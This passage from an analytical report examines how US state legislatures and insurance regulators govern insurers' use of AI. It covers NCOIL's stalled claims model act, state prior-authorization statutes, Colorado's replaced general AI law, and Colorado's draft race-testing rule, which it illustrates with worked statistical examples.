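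Finally, legislators answer to voters, and most commissioners do not. In NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), legislators described their constituents as "steadfast in asking for consumer safeguards" against AI and encouraged states to ensure "proper legislative oversight" of their insurance regulators. Elections are a weak check on such a technical subject, because few people choose a state senator based on insurance models. Still, legislators must vote on bills in public, while a department can settle a case with an insurer through an informal agreement that the public never sees.

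Some regulators accept part of this argument. At the September 2025 meeting, Mary Block of Vermont said her state already lets the commissioner write disclosure rules, but a model law would make the job easier. Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, wanted the NAIC to move toward a model law or regulation before other state or federal bodies stepped in. Iowa's Doug Ommen thought a model law was premature while departments were still developing their examination questions.

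### NCOIL's draft act on claims

NCOIL, the legislators' national body, tried to write such a law with its *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Assemblyman Erik Dilan of New York and Representative Forrest Bennett of Oklahoma sponsored the June 17 draft, which they based on two Florida bills that had failed that year, Senate Bill 794 and House Bill 1555. The draft's main rule is that a "qualified human professional" must make every decision to deny all or part of a claim.

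Suppose a homeowner claims $18,000 for storm damage to a roof, and the insurer's software attributes $7,000 of the damage to age. Under the draft, an adjuster could not simply accept that figure. The adjuster would have to:

1. analyze the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy without relying on the software;
2. check the accuracy of the software's output;
3. review any earlier decision on the claim by another adjuster.

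If the adjuster still denied the $7,000, the insurer would have to record the adjuster's name and title, the date and time, and the basis for the denial, including whatever the software contributed. Its letter to the homeowner would have to give a contact and state that no algorithm was the sole basis for the decision. The insurer would also have to explain in its claims manual how it uses such systems.

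The draft uses little of the power that supporters say legislatures have. It contains no penalty of its own and gives the homeowner no right to sue. It leaves the detailed rules to the commissioner, who could check compliance through market conduct examinations. A "qualified" person is anyone whom the state's insurance code allows to adjust or deny the claim, so an insurer could comply with its existing staff. Dilan told the committee that he had limited the draft to claims because he did not know how insurance companies use AI internally.

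Doctors supported the effort. When the committee introduced the draft in July 2025, Emily Carroll, an attorney at the American Medical Association (AMA), reported in *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (2025) that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, and that 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, about 96 of every 1,000 denials were reversed and 883 were never appealed.

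These figures show that many denials were wrong and that few people contested them, but they don't show that AI caused the errors. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, so the 81.7 percent rate would not hold for all 1,000. Carroll's evidence on AI was a survey in which 61 percent of physicians said they were concerned that AI was increasing denials or would do so.

The AMA wanted more than NCOIL's draft, whose requirements a claims adjuster with no medical training could meet. AMA policy is that a physician licensed in the state, and in the specialty that usually treats the condition, should review any automated recommendation to limit care. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2025) described the association's aim at the meeting as "meaningful review by qualified physicians".

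### What the industry objected to

Four trade associations, which together represent most of the US insurance industry, opposed the draft the day before its introduction. They were the ACLI for life insurers, AHIP for health insurers, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) for property and casualty insurers. In their *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025), they called the model law premature, objected to one rule for every line of insurance, and asked the committee to identify a risk that existing law did not cover. They also quoted NCOIL's own statement to the NAIC on June 30, less than two weeks after the date of its draft, that "legislative attempts around it might be difficult to keep pace" with AI.

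In the November 2025 debate, Matt Overturf of NAMIC took the regulators' view that existing insurance law already covers AI, and he saw no gap for a new statute to fill. Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana answered with the case of a home insurance agent who was stopped in the middle of a quote because the house was ineligible. The underwriter's only explanation was that "AI and other factors" had ruled it out. Overturf replied that the software was applying the same guidelines a person would have used, only sooner.

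Overturf may be right about the decision, but his reply doesn't address Lehman's complaint that nobody could explain it. The legislators also had trouble getting facts. Senator George Lang of Ohio asked how common AI was in the industry and whether insurers told customers when they used it. Overturf said usage varied by company and that he did not know of a current disclosure. Asked whether people still looked at basically every aspect of the work, he said he "would imagine so". An examiner could have demanded an insurer's records, but the legislators depended on what lobbyists could tell them.

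Wieske's objection was more practical: a human reviewer adds cost in many cases where there is nothing to judge. If a policy pays a fixed maximum and the customer has reached it, a person would only confirm the arithmetic. A duplicate claim for the same treatment on the same day also requires no judgment. He said that insurers in much of the health industry process more than 90 percent of claims automatically, and that the industry handles about three billion a year.

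If insurers automatically denied 5 percent of three billion claims a year, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each denial, the reviews would take 12.5 million hours. At $50 an hour, they would cost roughly $625 million, or about 21 cents for each claim processed. The 5 percent, the five minutes and the wage are assumptions, and the cost would fall unevenly. But on these numbers, a stronger reason than cost to exempt routine denials is that reviewing them would help almost nobody.

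Wieske's other point is harder to answer. A reviewer can close the case as the software suggests and still comply with a law that requires a person's involvement. His group proposed requiring governance, testing and disclosure for all of an insurer's uses of AI, including pricing, and letting the insurance department inspect the results. He told the committee that AI had written the first three drafts, which he then edited. Dave Almeida of Blood Cancer United, a patient group, called the proposal a step in the right direction but wanted specific rules for prior authorization.

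Some legislators doubted that AI was the problem. Lang expected AI to lower premiums and suggested a compromise in which insurers would disclose AI decisions and offer appeals to a person. Senator Lana Theis of Michigan, who had processed health claims in the 1990s, could not think of any part of that job that AI would not do faster and more accurately.

### What became of the draft

The November 2025 debate ended without a vote, and NCOIL had not adopted the act by August 2026. Instead, on April 19, 2026, the committee and NCOIL's executive committee adopted the resolution on state authority, which Dilan also sponsored. It encourages states to take steps that "may include the enactment of legislation" but includes no model text. Its more immediate purpose was to resist federal attempts to override state AI law.

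The committee heard presentations on insurers' AI in July 2026 but did not consider the act, according to that month's newsletter from NCOIL (2026). The August newsletter from NCOIL (2026) listed the texts adopted that year and the drafts pending for the November annual meeting, and the act was on neither list. Legislators can agree on narrower questions. According to the same lists, they adopted a model act on life insurers' use of genetic information and were still working on one about insurers' use of aerial images, which can lead an insurer to drop a home because of how its roof looks.

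NCOIL's model acts come up for readoption every five years and lapse if members do not renew them. This partly addresses the worry about outdated standards, but a model's lapse does not repeal the statutes that states have already based on it.

### Health insurance statutes since 2024

States passed their own laws without waiting for NCOIL. Much of the later legislation built on California's Senate Bill 1120, which passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It covers utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; only a physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. Insurers must also apply their tools fairly, avoid discrimination and open the tools to audits by the state agencies that oversee health plans and insurers.

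California's approach avoids Wieske's objection about routine claims because software can still reject duplicate bills and claims for exhausted benefits, which involve no medical judgment. AHIP's Miranda Motter told NCOIL that health insurers do not use AI to deny prior authorizations when clinical issues are involved. If so, a law like California's would place little burden on them.

Four more states passed bills in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Nebraska's bill forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the sole basis for a medical necessity denial and requires them to disclose AI in their review systems. Maryland's bill requires insurers to base AI decisions on the patient's own history, not on group data. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may audit the automated systems that insurers use in these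 reviews.

According to the AMA, Arizona's legislators began with a bill about AI and ended with one that does not depend on the technology. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The rule would apply equally to a recommendation from a spreadsheet, a chatbot or a junior colleague. Arizona's text is a good answer to the claim that AI statutes must quickly become outdated, because it regulates the medical director's conduct and needs no definition of AI.

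The 2026 laws added regular reporting to the state. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describe four such laws.

| 2026 law | What it limits or adds | What insurers must disclose | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 1563 | Builds on the limits in the 2025 law | Quarterly counts of denials to the commissioner, with the type of service and whether AI was involved | June 1, 2026 |
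| Washington SB 5395 | Only qualified health professionals may deny care; AI may not be the sole means | Annual number of prior authorization denials in which AI assisted | June 11, 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Decisions must reflect the patient's own history and circumstances | Annual certification to the insurance department that AI does not rely on group data or discriminate | October 1, 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | Reviewers must use independent medical judgment | AI use, to the department, doctors and patients; approval and denial statistics, to the public | January 1, 2027 |

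Maryland's statute is the most useful for finding harm. The state's commissioner can investigate an insurer whose denials rise sharply, particularly for emergency care, without waiting for complaints. Wieske estimated that a typical department handles around 11,000 complaints a year, which is tiny compared with the number of claims insurers process. But a count of AI-assisted denials doesn't show how many were wrong. Maryland could help show this by publishing how often appeals succeed when AI was involved and when it was not.

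Other states focused on who makes the decision. Indiana's House Bill 1271, in force since July 1, 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding, or paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, without a human review of the medical record. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists existing penalties for violations but no new fine. It also lists a duty to disclose when an insurer used AI to deny or downcode. Georgia's Senate Bill 544, which takes effect in January 2027, expressly permits AI in prior authorization but requires a licensed provider to review and approve any denial.

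The strength of a review requirement depends heavily on its wording. Utah requires the reviewer to reach an independent medical judgment, while Georgia requires a provider to review and approve the denial. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 (2026) would have been weaker still. It would have required a qualified person to review each decision without forbidding that person to rely on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). The bill would have let the insurance commissioner audit insurers' AI at any time, so insurers would have needed to keep records. It would have imposed no duty to notify patients.

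A reviewer who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day spends an average of 96 seconds on each. That might satisfy a requirement of review and approval, but it would be hard to defend as independent medical judgment. An examiner could check how carefully cases are reviewed by asking for the time spent on each one.

Minnesota's House and Senate passed a similar bill by wide margins on May 16 and 17, 2026. It would bar health insurers from deciding prior authorization solely on AI recommendations, and it went to Governor Tim Walz on May 20, the Columbia Gorge News reported. The 2026 list of seven enacted laws from RISE, a health insurance professional association, did not include any from Minnesota or Oklahoma.

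These laws are popular, but most bills still fail. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* shows that legislators had introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in 2026 and that governors in 22 states had signed 33. That total includes laws on chatbots and doctors' use of AI as well as insurance.

The insurance department enforces most of the insurance statutes, so a patient depends on the commissioner even when a legislature wrote the rule. Legislators could have let patients sue. Silverboard and colleagues report that Oregon did this in 2026 for people harmed by AI companions and chatbots. Cole and colleagues found no enacted AI law that gives consumers the same express right against an insurer, though supporters of legislatures say new rights to sue are most needed in insurance.

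It is too early to judge the 2026 laws by their results, since the four in the table took effect in June 2026 or later. Public Citizen's *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions* attributes a rise in denials, many of them wrongful, to AI, while AHIP denies that insurers use it to refuse care on clinical grounds. Maryland's and Washington's reports should give outsiders the first regular figures for checking both claims.

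### Why underwriting is mostly missing

None of these health statutes would help Walker. Most cover only medical necessity or prior authorization, which have no equivalent in a life insurance application.

One reason is that health claims have organized advocates. When an insurer refuses care, doctors lose payment and time, and patients usually know about it. Someone refused coverage can apply elsewhere and has no professional body to speak for her. A legislator like Lehman hears about an underwriting case only if an agent calls. There is also a reasonable argument for starting with health care, because a wrong denial can delay urgent treatment.

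NCOIL's archive lists a 2021 amendment defining proxy discrimination, a 2021 resolution on AI in underwriting, and a 2023 Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act. In 2026, a Hawaii bill proposed a governance framework for insurers' AI consistent with existing regulatory expectations, along the lines Wieske suggested. The bill also addresses people who lose home coverage because of aerial images they never saw (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026).

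The main exception is Colorado's 2021 statute on insurers' use of outside data, under which the state's Division of Insurance writes the detailed rules. Colorado's later attempt to regulate AI across the whole economy went differently.

### Colorado's general AI law

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially contribute to important decisions about employment, loans, housing, education, health care, insurance, legal services or government services. Developers of these systems and companies using them would have to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined such discrimination to include unlawful differences in results as well as in treatment.

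A large landlord that bought a tenant-scoring model, for example, would have had to run a risk management program and complete a yearly impact assessment describing the model's purpose, the data it used, its known risks of discrimination and how the landlord monitored it. The landlord would also have had to tell applicants that it used the model. If it refused someone, it would have had to give the reasons, let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

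A company that did all this would gain a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the attorney general would have to overcome to win a case. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so rejected rental applicants could not sue under it.

The general act listed insurance among its covered decisions, but it would have treated an insurer subject to the 2021 insurance statute and its rules as compliant. A life insurance applicant in Colorado would therefore have gained protection from the Division of Insurance's rules, not from the attorney general.

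The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis had signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before then. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, after heavy lobbying, they only delayed it until June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act. It argued, among other things, that the law violated the First Amendment by pressuring the company to alter the output of its chatbot, Grok. The Justice Department joined the case. Manatt Health's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) lists this as one of several signs of greater federal activity on AI that quarter. In May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act weeks before it was due to take effect and delayed the start of regulation again, to January 1, 2027.

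| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences one |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty of care; existing discrimination law still applies |
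| Testing | Risk management program and yearly impact assessments | Neither; developers document their systems and users keep records |
| Rights after a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, appeal to a person where feasible | Explanation, correction of wrong data, human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Insurers | Counted as complying if subject to the 2021 insurance statute | Remain with their own regulator, by the commissioner's account |

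Conway said in August 2026 that this last arrangement suited insurers because they "got to stay with the regulatory body that they understood and knew" and did not have to worry about a second one (S&P Global, 2026). He used this argument to urge other commissioners to support a model law. The prospect of a general AI law can therefore strengthen an insurance department's position, even where the law does not cover insurers.

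### A failed rule or a corrected one

There is good evidence that Colorado's legislature could not keep a rule in place. It passed the act in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and repealed it in 2026, and no refused tenant or job applicant ever gained a right under it. Companies that waited were better off than those that prepared for the first two start dates, because some of that preparation was wasted. This gives companies a reason to wait next time.

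Legislators who supported the change can reply that they fixed a law after the governor who signed it had asked for revisions. The replacement keeps most of the rights that an individual could use. If the landlord's model confused an applicant with someone who had been evicted, the applicant could still get an explanation, correct the record and ask a person to reconsider. A statute that grants these rights without requiring each company to predict every form of discrimination may also be easier to follow and to defend in court.

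But the legislature also removed the yearly impact assessment, the part of the 2024 act most likely to reveal racial disparities that individual applicants cannot detect. Suppose a tenant-screening score is accurate about each applicant's record but marks down one racial group far more often, without predicting unpaid rent any better. No applicant could discover this from a single explanation, and correcting the data would not help because the data is accurate. Existing discrimination law may still forbid the result, but someone has to detect the disparity before that law can be enforced.

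The legislature also replaced the law without having seen it in operation. It was responding to predicted costs, a lawsuit and political pressure, not to evidence that impact assessments had failed or that companies had found them unworkable. Delaying the assessments for a small group of companies while requiring them of the rest would have produced some evidence on both points.

Narrower statutes have been more stable. California's limits on AI in medical denials have been in force since January 2025, and other states have copied them. Colorado's legislature enacted House Bill 1139, on AI in coverage decisions, the same year it replaced the general 2024 act. A rule that a health professional must make a medical denial affects one industry, can be stated in a sentence, and has doctors to defend it. The 2024 act affected employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and software companies at once,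 which gave them all a reason to oppose it.

The repeal came before any court had ruled on xAI's constitutional claims, so the suit did not settle whether a state may impose a duty of care on AI developers. A challenge to the replacement would have to target different provisions, such as its requirements for notices and explanations. The attorney general can write rules under the new act, and its effect will depend largely on them. For example, a weak rule might let a landlord tell a refused tenant only that a score was too low, while a stronger rule would require the landlord to identify the eviction record behind the score.

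## The case for a statute that a regulator carries out, and Colorado's trial of it

In a third arrangement, the legislature passes a statute that creates the duty and the penalties, and the insurance department writes the technical rules and checks that companies follow them. Colorado chose this arrangement in 2021 for insurers' use of outside data. Life, auto and health insurers there now have binding obligations, but the state's Division of Insurance has not adopted the test for racial discrimination that the law most depends on.

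### Authority from the legislature, detail from the regulator

Suppose an insurer using a credit-based score rejects more Black applicants than White ones. Whether it may keep using the score is a question of fairness that divides the public, and supporters of this arrangement think elected legislators should answer it. Measuring the difference is a technical task that involves choosing a statistical model, deciding how to estimate race when the insurer never asked, and setting the size of gap that calls for action. Legislators seldom have the time or training for this, but an insurance department can hire people who do.

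The arrangement also makes up for weaknesses in the other two. An insurer can ignore a bulletin without penalty, but not a regulation backed by a statute. A department can amend its regulation when the Census Bureau publishes new data, while a legislature that had written the old data into a statute would have to pass another bill.

The statute also gives the department some protection in court. If the department ordered insurers to correct racial disparities under an ordinary unfair trade practices act, they could argue that the legislature had banned only treating similar risks differently. Colorado's insurers can't easily argue that, because the legislature defined unfair discrimination partly by its results.

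The main objection is that legislators can take credit for a ban and leave the regulator to decide what it forbids. Insurers then fight over the details at the insurance department, where few voters are watching. If the department never settles them, the ban may have little effect.

### When legislators choose to delegate

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, describes the main danger for legislators. An agency learns more about its subject than the legislators who gave it power, and its policy may drift from what they wanted and be difficult to correct. Suppose legislators pass a law expecting insurers to investigate any approval gap above 5 percentage points, but the department sets the threshold at 10. If one chamber still wants 5 and the other now accepts 10, no bill passes and the department's choice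 stands.

Legislators can try to prevent this by controlling the agency's procedures from the start. They can require it to hold hearings, consider particular evidence or report to them every year. They can also decide who takes part and who carries the burden of proof, which helps the groups they favor without anyone having to monitor each decision.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compared Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details in committee takes legislators time, and bargaining can fill the bill with favors. Handing the details to an agency saves that effort but risks a policy they dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore expected legislators to delegate more when a subject is technical and less when the other party controls the executive branch, and they found both patterns in major federal laws from the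 decades after the Second World War.

John Huber and Charles Shipan tested similar ideas on the states in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They compared state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and treated longer laws as leaving agencies less discretion. Legislators wrote longer laws when they were at odds with the governor and had the resources to draft in detail. They could write shorter ones when they had other ways to control an agency, such as a power to veto its rules.

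On these theories, Colorado's legislators had good reason to delegate in 2021. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, the subject was technical, and the legislature meets for only about four months a year. The bill passed the Senate 21–14 and the House 41–23 (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). When Governor Jared Polis signed it, consumer groups praised him and the insurance commissioner, Michael Conway (Consumer Federation of America, *Important Insurance Anti-Discrimination Bill Becomes Law*, 2021).

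Three years later Polis had reservations about the general AI act, SB 24-205, and legislators wrote far more of its duties into the text. That is consistent with Huber and Shipan's finding, although the act also covered eight fields with no single regulator.

### What legislators decided in 2021

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) covers insurers' marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims management, along with health insurers' review and payment of care. It protects nine traits: race, color, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and gender expression.

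The statute has two bans. The first forbids unfair discrimination on those grounds. The second forbids insurers to use external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or models built on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates. ECDIS are data that supplement traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and court records. Because the second ban applies "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", much of its force depends on the rules the Division writes.

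The legislature defined unfair discrimination by three conditions. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait. Its use must lead to disproportionately worse outcomes for people with that trait, such as more refusals. The disadvantage must also be larger than a reasonable relationship to the insurer's losses and costs would explain.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a score gives Black applicants low scores more often. If low scorers die at twice the usual rate in every racial group, an insurer could probably defend refusing more of them. If they die only 2 percent more often and the insurer refuses them five times as often, it probably could not. The legislature did not set a threshold between these two cases.

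Colorado's legislators put controls on the commissioner, much as McCubbins and colleagues would expect. The commissioner must hold public meetings with insurers, agents and consumer representatives for each type of insurance, and consider whether a rule would threaten insurers' solvency. The rules must give companies a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and let them use data that the Division of Insurance has already cleared.

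The Division also had to report to legislative committees each year on its rules and any resulting changes in insurance rates. That duty expired on July 1, 2025, before there was a testing rule to report on. Legislators barred any rule from taking effect before January 1, 2023, but set no deadline for the commissioner to finish. These choices left them with little control over a slow rulemaking.

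The statute gives refused applicants little direct help. The information insurers give the Division is confidential, and nobody can subpoena it or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit. The statute also exempts traditional underwriting factors from testing unless an insurer combines them with ECDIS in a model. It doesn't cover title insurance or most commercial policies, and it doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race.

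### What insurers must document and report

The Division began with companies' internal controls. Jason Lapham, its director of big data and AI policy, said that some insurers had "fairly little to no governance" of outside data or AI tools, a remark reproduced in BCLP's *The Future of Insurance* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Regulation 10-1-1* took effect for life insurers on November 14, 2023. An insurer that uses ECDIS must:

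1. have its board or a board committee oversee the program, make senior managers accountable, and form a group from departments such as legal, underwriting and data science;
2. keep an inventory of every external data source, algorithm and model, with its version, purpose and outputs, and explain any material change;
3. rank the risks of each use by its effect on consumers;
4. document its tests for unfair discrimination and any steps it took in response, and monitor its models for drift;
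5. document how it chooses vendors, and remain responsible for what they supply;
6. give people who complain about an adverse decision the information they need to act on it;
7. review the whole program every year.

Much of this resembles the NAIC's model bulletin, but in Colorado an insurer that doesn't comply risks fines, an order to stop or the loss of its license. Insurers that use ECDIS must send the Division a report of no more than ten pages each year, in which an officer attests that the company complies. A company that cannot attest must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that don't use ECDIS must sign a statement saying so.

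If Denise Walker lived in Colorado, the regulation would apply to the insurer's refusal to cover her, because court records count as ECDIS. The insurer would need to list the eviction data in its inventory and have a process for giving her enough information to challenge the decision, though she would have to complain first. New York's letter would be better for her in that respect, because the department expects insurers to name the source when they refuse someone.

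The statute protects nine traits, but the Division's regulation requires insurers to look only for unfair discrimination by race. An insurer whose model disadvantaged disabled applicants would still be subject to the statute's general ban, but the regulation would not require it to look for the problem.

In 2025 the Division extended the regulation to private auto insurance and health plans. It had proposed the change on December 6, 2024, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), and had adopted it by early September 2025.

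| | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation took effect | November 14, 2023 | October 15, 2025 |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First compliance report due | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later reports due | Every December 1 | Every July 1 |

The extension also changed the rule's requirements. For auto insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) counts telematics (data on how a customer drives) as ECDIS. For health insurers, it excludes patients' medical records from ECDIS and requires a health care provider acting for the insurer to take final responsibility when ECDIS or a model that uses them informs a decision to deny or modify care. All three types of insurer now have to ensure that outside data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. An insurer that matched Walker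 with another woman's eviction would have trouble showing that its data was credible.

The Division also changed the wording of the 2023 requirement that life insurers correct discrimination "if detected". Since 2025 the regulation has referred to detection through testing requirements that the Division establishes. Until those requirements exist, an insurer can argue that its duty under the regulation to correct a model has not begun.

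### The draft testing rule, step by step

The Division released a draft of its testing requirements on September 27, 2023, six days after it adopted the original regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft applied only to life underwriting and set April 1, 2024, as the due date for the first results.

Colorado first planned to collect applicants' names, addresses and outcomes, estimate their race and run the tests itself. Gen Re's *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance* explains that the state gave the job to insurers because of concern about handing over personal information. This protected privacy but left companies to do the analysis that might incriminate them.

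The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have insurers estimate applicants' race using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). For each racial group, the method multiplies the group's share of people with the applicant's surname by the proportion of the group with the applicant's first name and the proportion living in the applicant's neighborhood. It then divides each result by the total for all groups so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The method assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname, first name and address are unrelated to one another.

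Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of people with this surname | People per 10,000 in the group with this first name | People per million in the group living in this neighborhood | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 13% |
| Black | 0.40 | 20 | 40 | 320 | 85% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 1% |
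| Asian Pacific Islander | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1% |

From the surname alone, the applicant is more likely to be White. The first name and address reverse that estimate.

**Comparing approvals.** The insurer would then use a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare each group's approval rate with that of White applicants. It could allow for policy type, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. Suppose those factors are the same across groups and an insurer has 8,000 applicants:

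| Estimated group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Gap from White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% | None |
| Black | 1,000 | 820 | 82% | 8 points lower |
| Hispanic | 800 | 704 | 88% | 2 points lower |
| Asian Pacific Islander | 200 | 182 | 91% | 1 point higher |

The draft requires further investigation of a gap that has a p-value below 0.05 and is at least 5 percentage points. A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time. The 8-point gap for Black applicants meets both thresholds, so the insurer would have to investigate it further. Testing would stop for Hispanic applicants, whose gap has a p-value of about 0.08, and for Asian Pacific Islander applicants.

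The insurer would make a similar comparison of the annual premium for each $1,000 of cover. Suppose the average is $2.00 across all policies, $2.14 for Black customers and $2.06 for Hispanic customers, and both groups' differences from White customers are statistically significant. The Black customers' rate is 7 percent above the overall average, over the draft's 5 percent limit. On a $250,000 policy, that rate comes to $535 a year, compared with $500 at the overall average. The Hispanic customers' rate is 3 percent above the average, so the insurer would not need to look further into their premiums.

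The draft's significance test compares a group with White customers, but its 5 percent limit compares the group with the average for all customers, including the group itself. If half of an insurer's customers were Black and paid $2.14, and the other half were White and paid $2.00, the average would be $2.07. Black customers would pay 7 percent more than White customers but only 3.4 percent more than the average, so the insurer would pass.

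When a gap passes both thresholds, the insurer has to find which variables contribute to it. For approvals, it fits one model with all its underwriting variables, then a second that adds estimated race. It compares the coefficients, which show how strongly each variable affects approval. Suppose the coefficient for a court-records score is −0.60 in the first model and −0.35 in the second. A one-point rise in the score then cuts the odds of approval by about 45 percent in the first model and about 30 percent in the second. The score appeared more important in the first model because it partly reflected the difference between racial groups.

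Under the draft, if an ECDIS variable's coefficient changes, both the variable and the model that uses it are unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must act immediately. The draft sets no minimum change, so a shift from −0.200 to −0.198 would count.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) objected to this in a letter to Conway that otherwise supported testing. It pointed out that adding any variable to a regression often changes the coefficients of the others, so many harmless variables would fail.

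The opposite error is also possible, because the draft is based on approvals and not on deaths. The score from the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants flags 50 of the 500 people in group A and 250 of the 500 in group B. Within each group, flagged people die no more often than others. Suppose an insurer approves 20 percent of flagged applicants and 96 percent of the rest, whichever group they belong to.

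It would approve 442 people in group A, or 88.4 percent, and 290 in group B, or 58 percent. That 30-point gap would trigger variable testing. But the insurer treats flagged people alike in both groups, so adding group membership to the model would leave the score's coefficient unchanged. The score would pass the test even though it does not predict deaths and mainly separates group B from group A.

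A better test would check whether the score predicts deaths within each group, which is closer to the legislature's definition. But few life insurance customers die in the first years of a policy, so a single insurer might wait a decade for enough data. The Division could have insurers pool their records or use existing mortality studies.

### How errors in estimated race change the result

BIFSG is more useful for comparing large groups than for classifying individuals, but its errors can still move a company across the 5-point line. Suppose an insurer has 6,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants, and BIFSG mislabels 300 of each. The group it labels Black then has 700 Black and 300 White applicants, and the group it labels White has 5,700 White and 300 Black applicants.

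If the true approval rates are 90 percent for White applicants and 83 percent for Black applicants, the true gap is 7 points. If the mislabeled people are typical of their own groups, the insurer will find:

- labeled Black: 0.70 × 83 + 0.30 × 90 = 85.1 percent approved
- labeled White: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 83 = 89.65 percent approved

The measured gap is 4.55 points, so the insurer can stop testing. Random labeling mistakes mix the groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. If the insurer knew the error rates, it could correct for this. Black applicants make up 70 percent of one labeled group and 5 percent of the other, a difference of 65 percentage points, and dividing 4.55 by 0.65 gives the true gap of 7 points.

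That correction fails when the mistakes aren't random. BIFSG uses addresses, and an insurer's purchased data may depend on addresses too. Suppose the insurer approves 83 percent of the applicants BIFSG labels Black, whatever their actual race, and 90 percent of everyone else. The measured gap is 7 points, but the actual approval rates are 85.1 percent for Black applicants and 89.65 percent for White applicants, a gap of 4.55 points. The insurer would have to investigate even though its true gap is under the limit.

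The choices left to the insurer can also affect the result. It could count the applicant in the BIFSG example entirely as Black, or as 85 percent Black and 13 percent White. The actuaries warned that this choice, or the use of 2010 instead of 2020 census data, could change the conclusion about discrimination. A company could try several versions and report the one it passed. The Division could reduce this risk by specifying one version and asking for results from a second.

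Small insurers pose another problem. If a company approved 270 of 300 White applicants and 41 of 50 Black applicants, the rates would be 90 and 82 percent, the same as in the larger example. But the p-value would be about 0.10, so the company could stop testing. The actuaries also questioned why insurers could allow for tobacco use but not health history when comparing approvals. If health history is left out, a gap might reflect differences in illness rather than anything in the purchased data.

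These are good reasons to revise the draft, but most have workable answers. The Division would have learned which insurers to examine first even from a flawed test.

### The waiver and the 2026 filings

The Division has not adopted the draft or a replacement. The ACLI presented its own version in June 2024, and the Division held a meeting on it that September, according to Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025) in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*.

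Meanwhile, life insurers were preparing compliance reports that had to describe their tests, but the Division had not told them which tests to run. They asked it what to write, and in October 2024 it issued a bulletin that waived this part of the report. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 and required later reports to describe testing.

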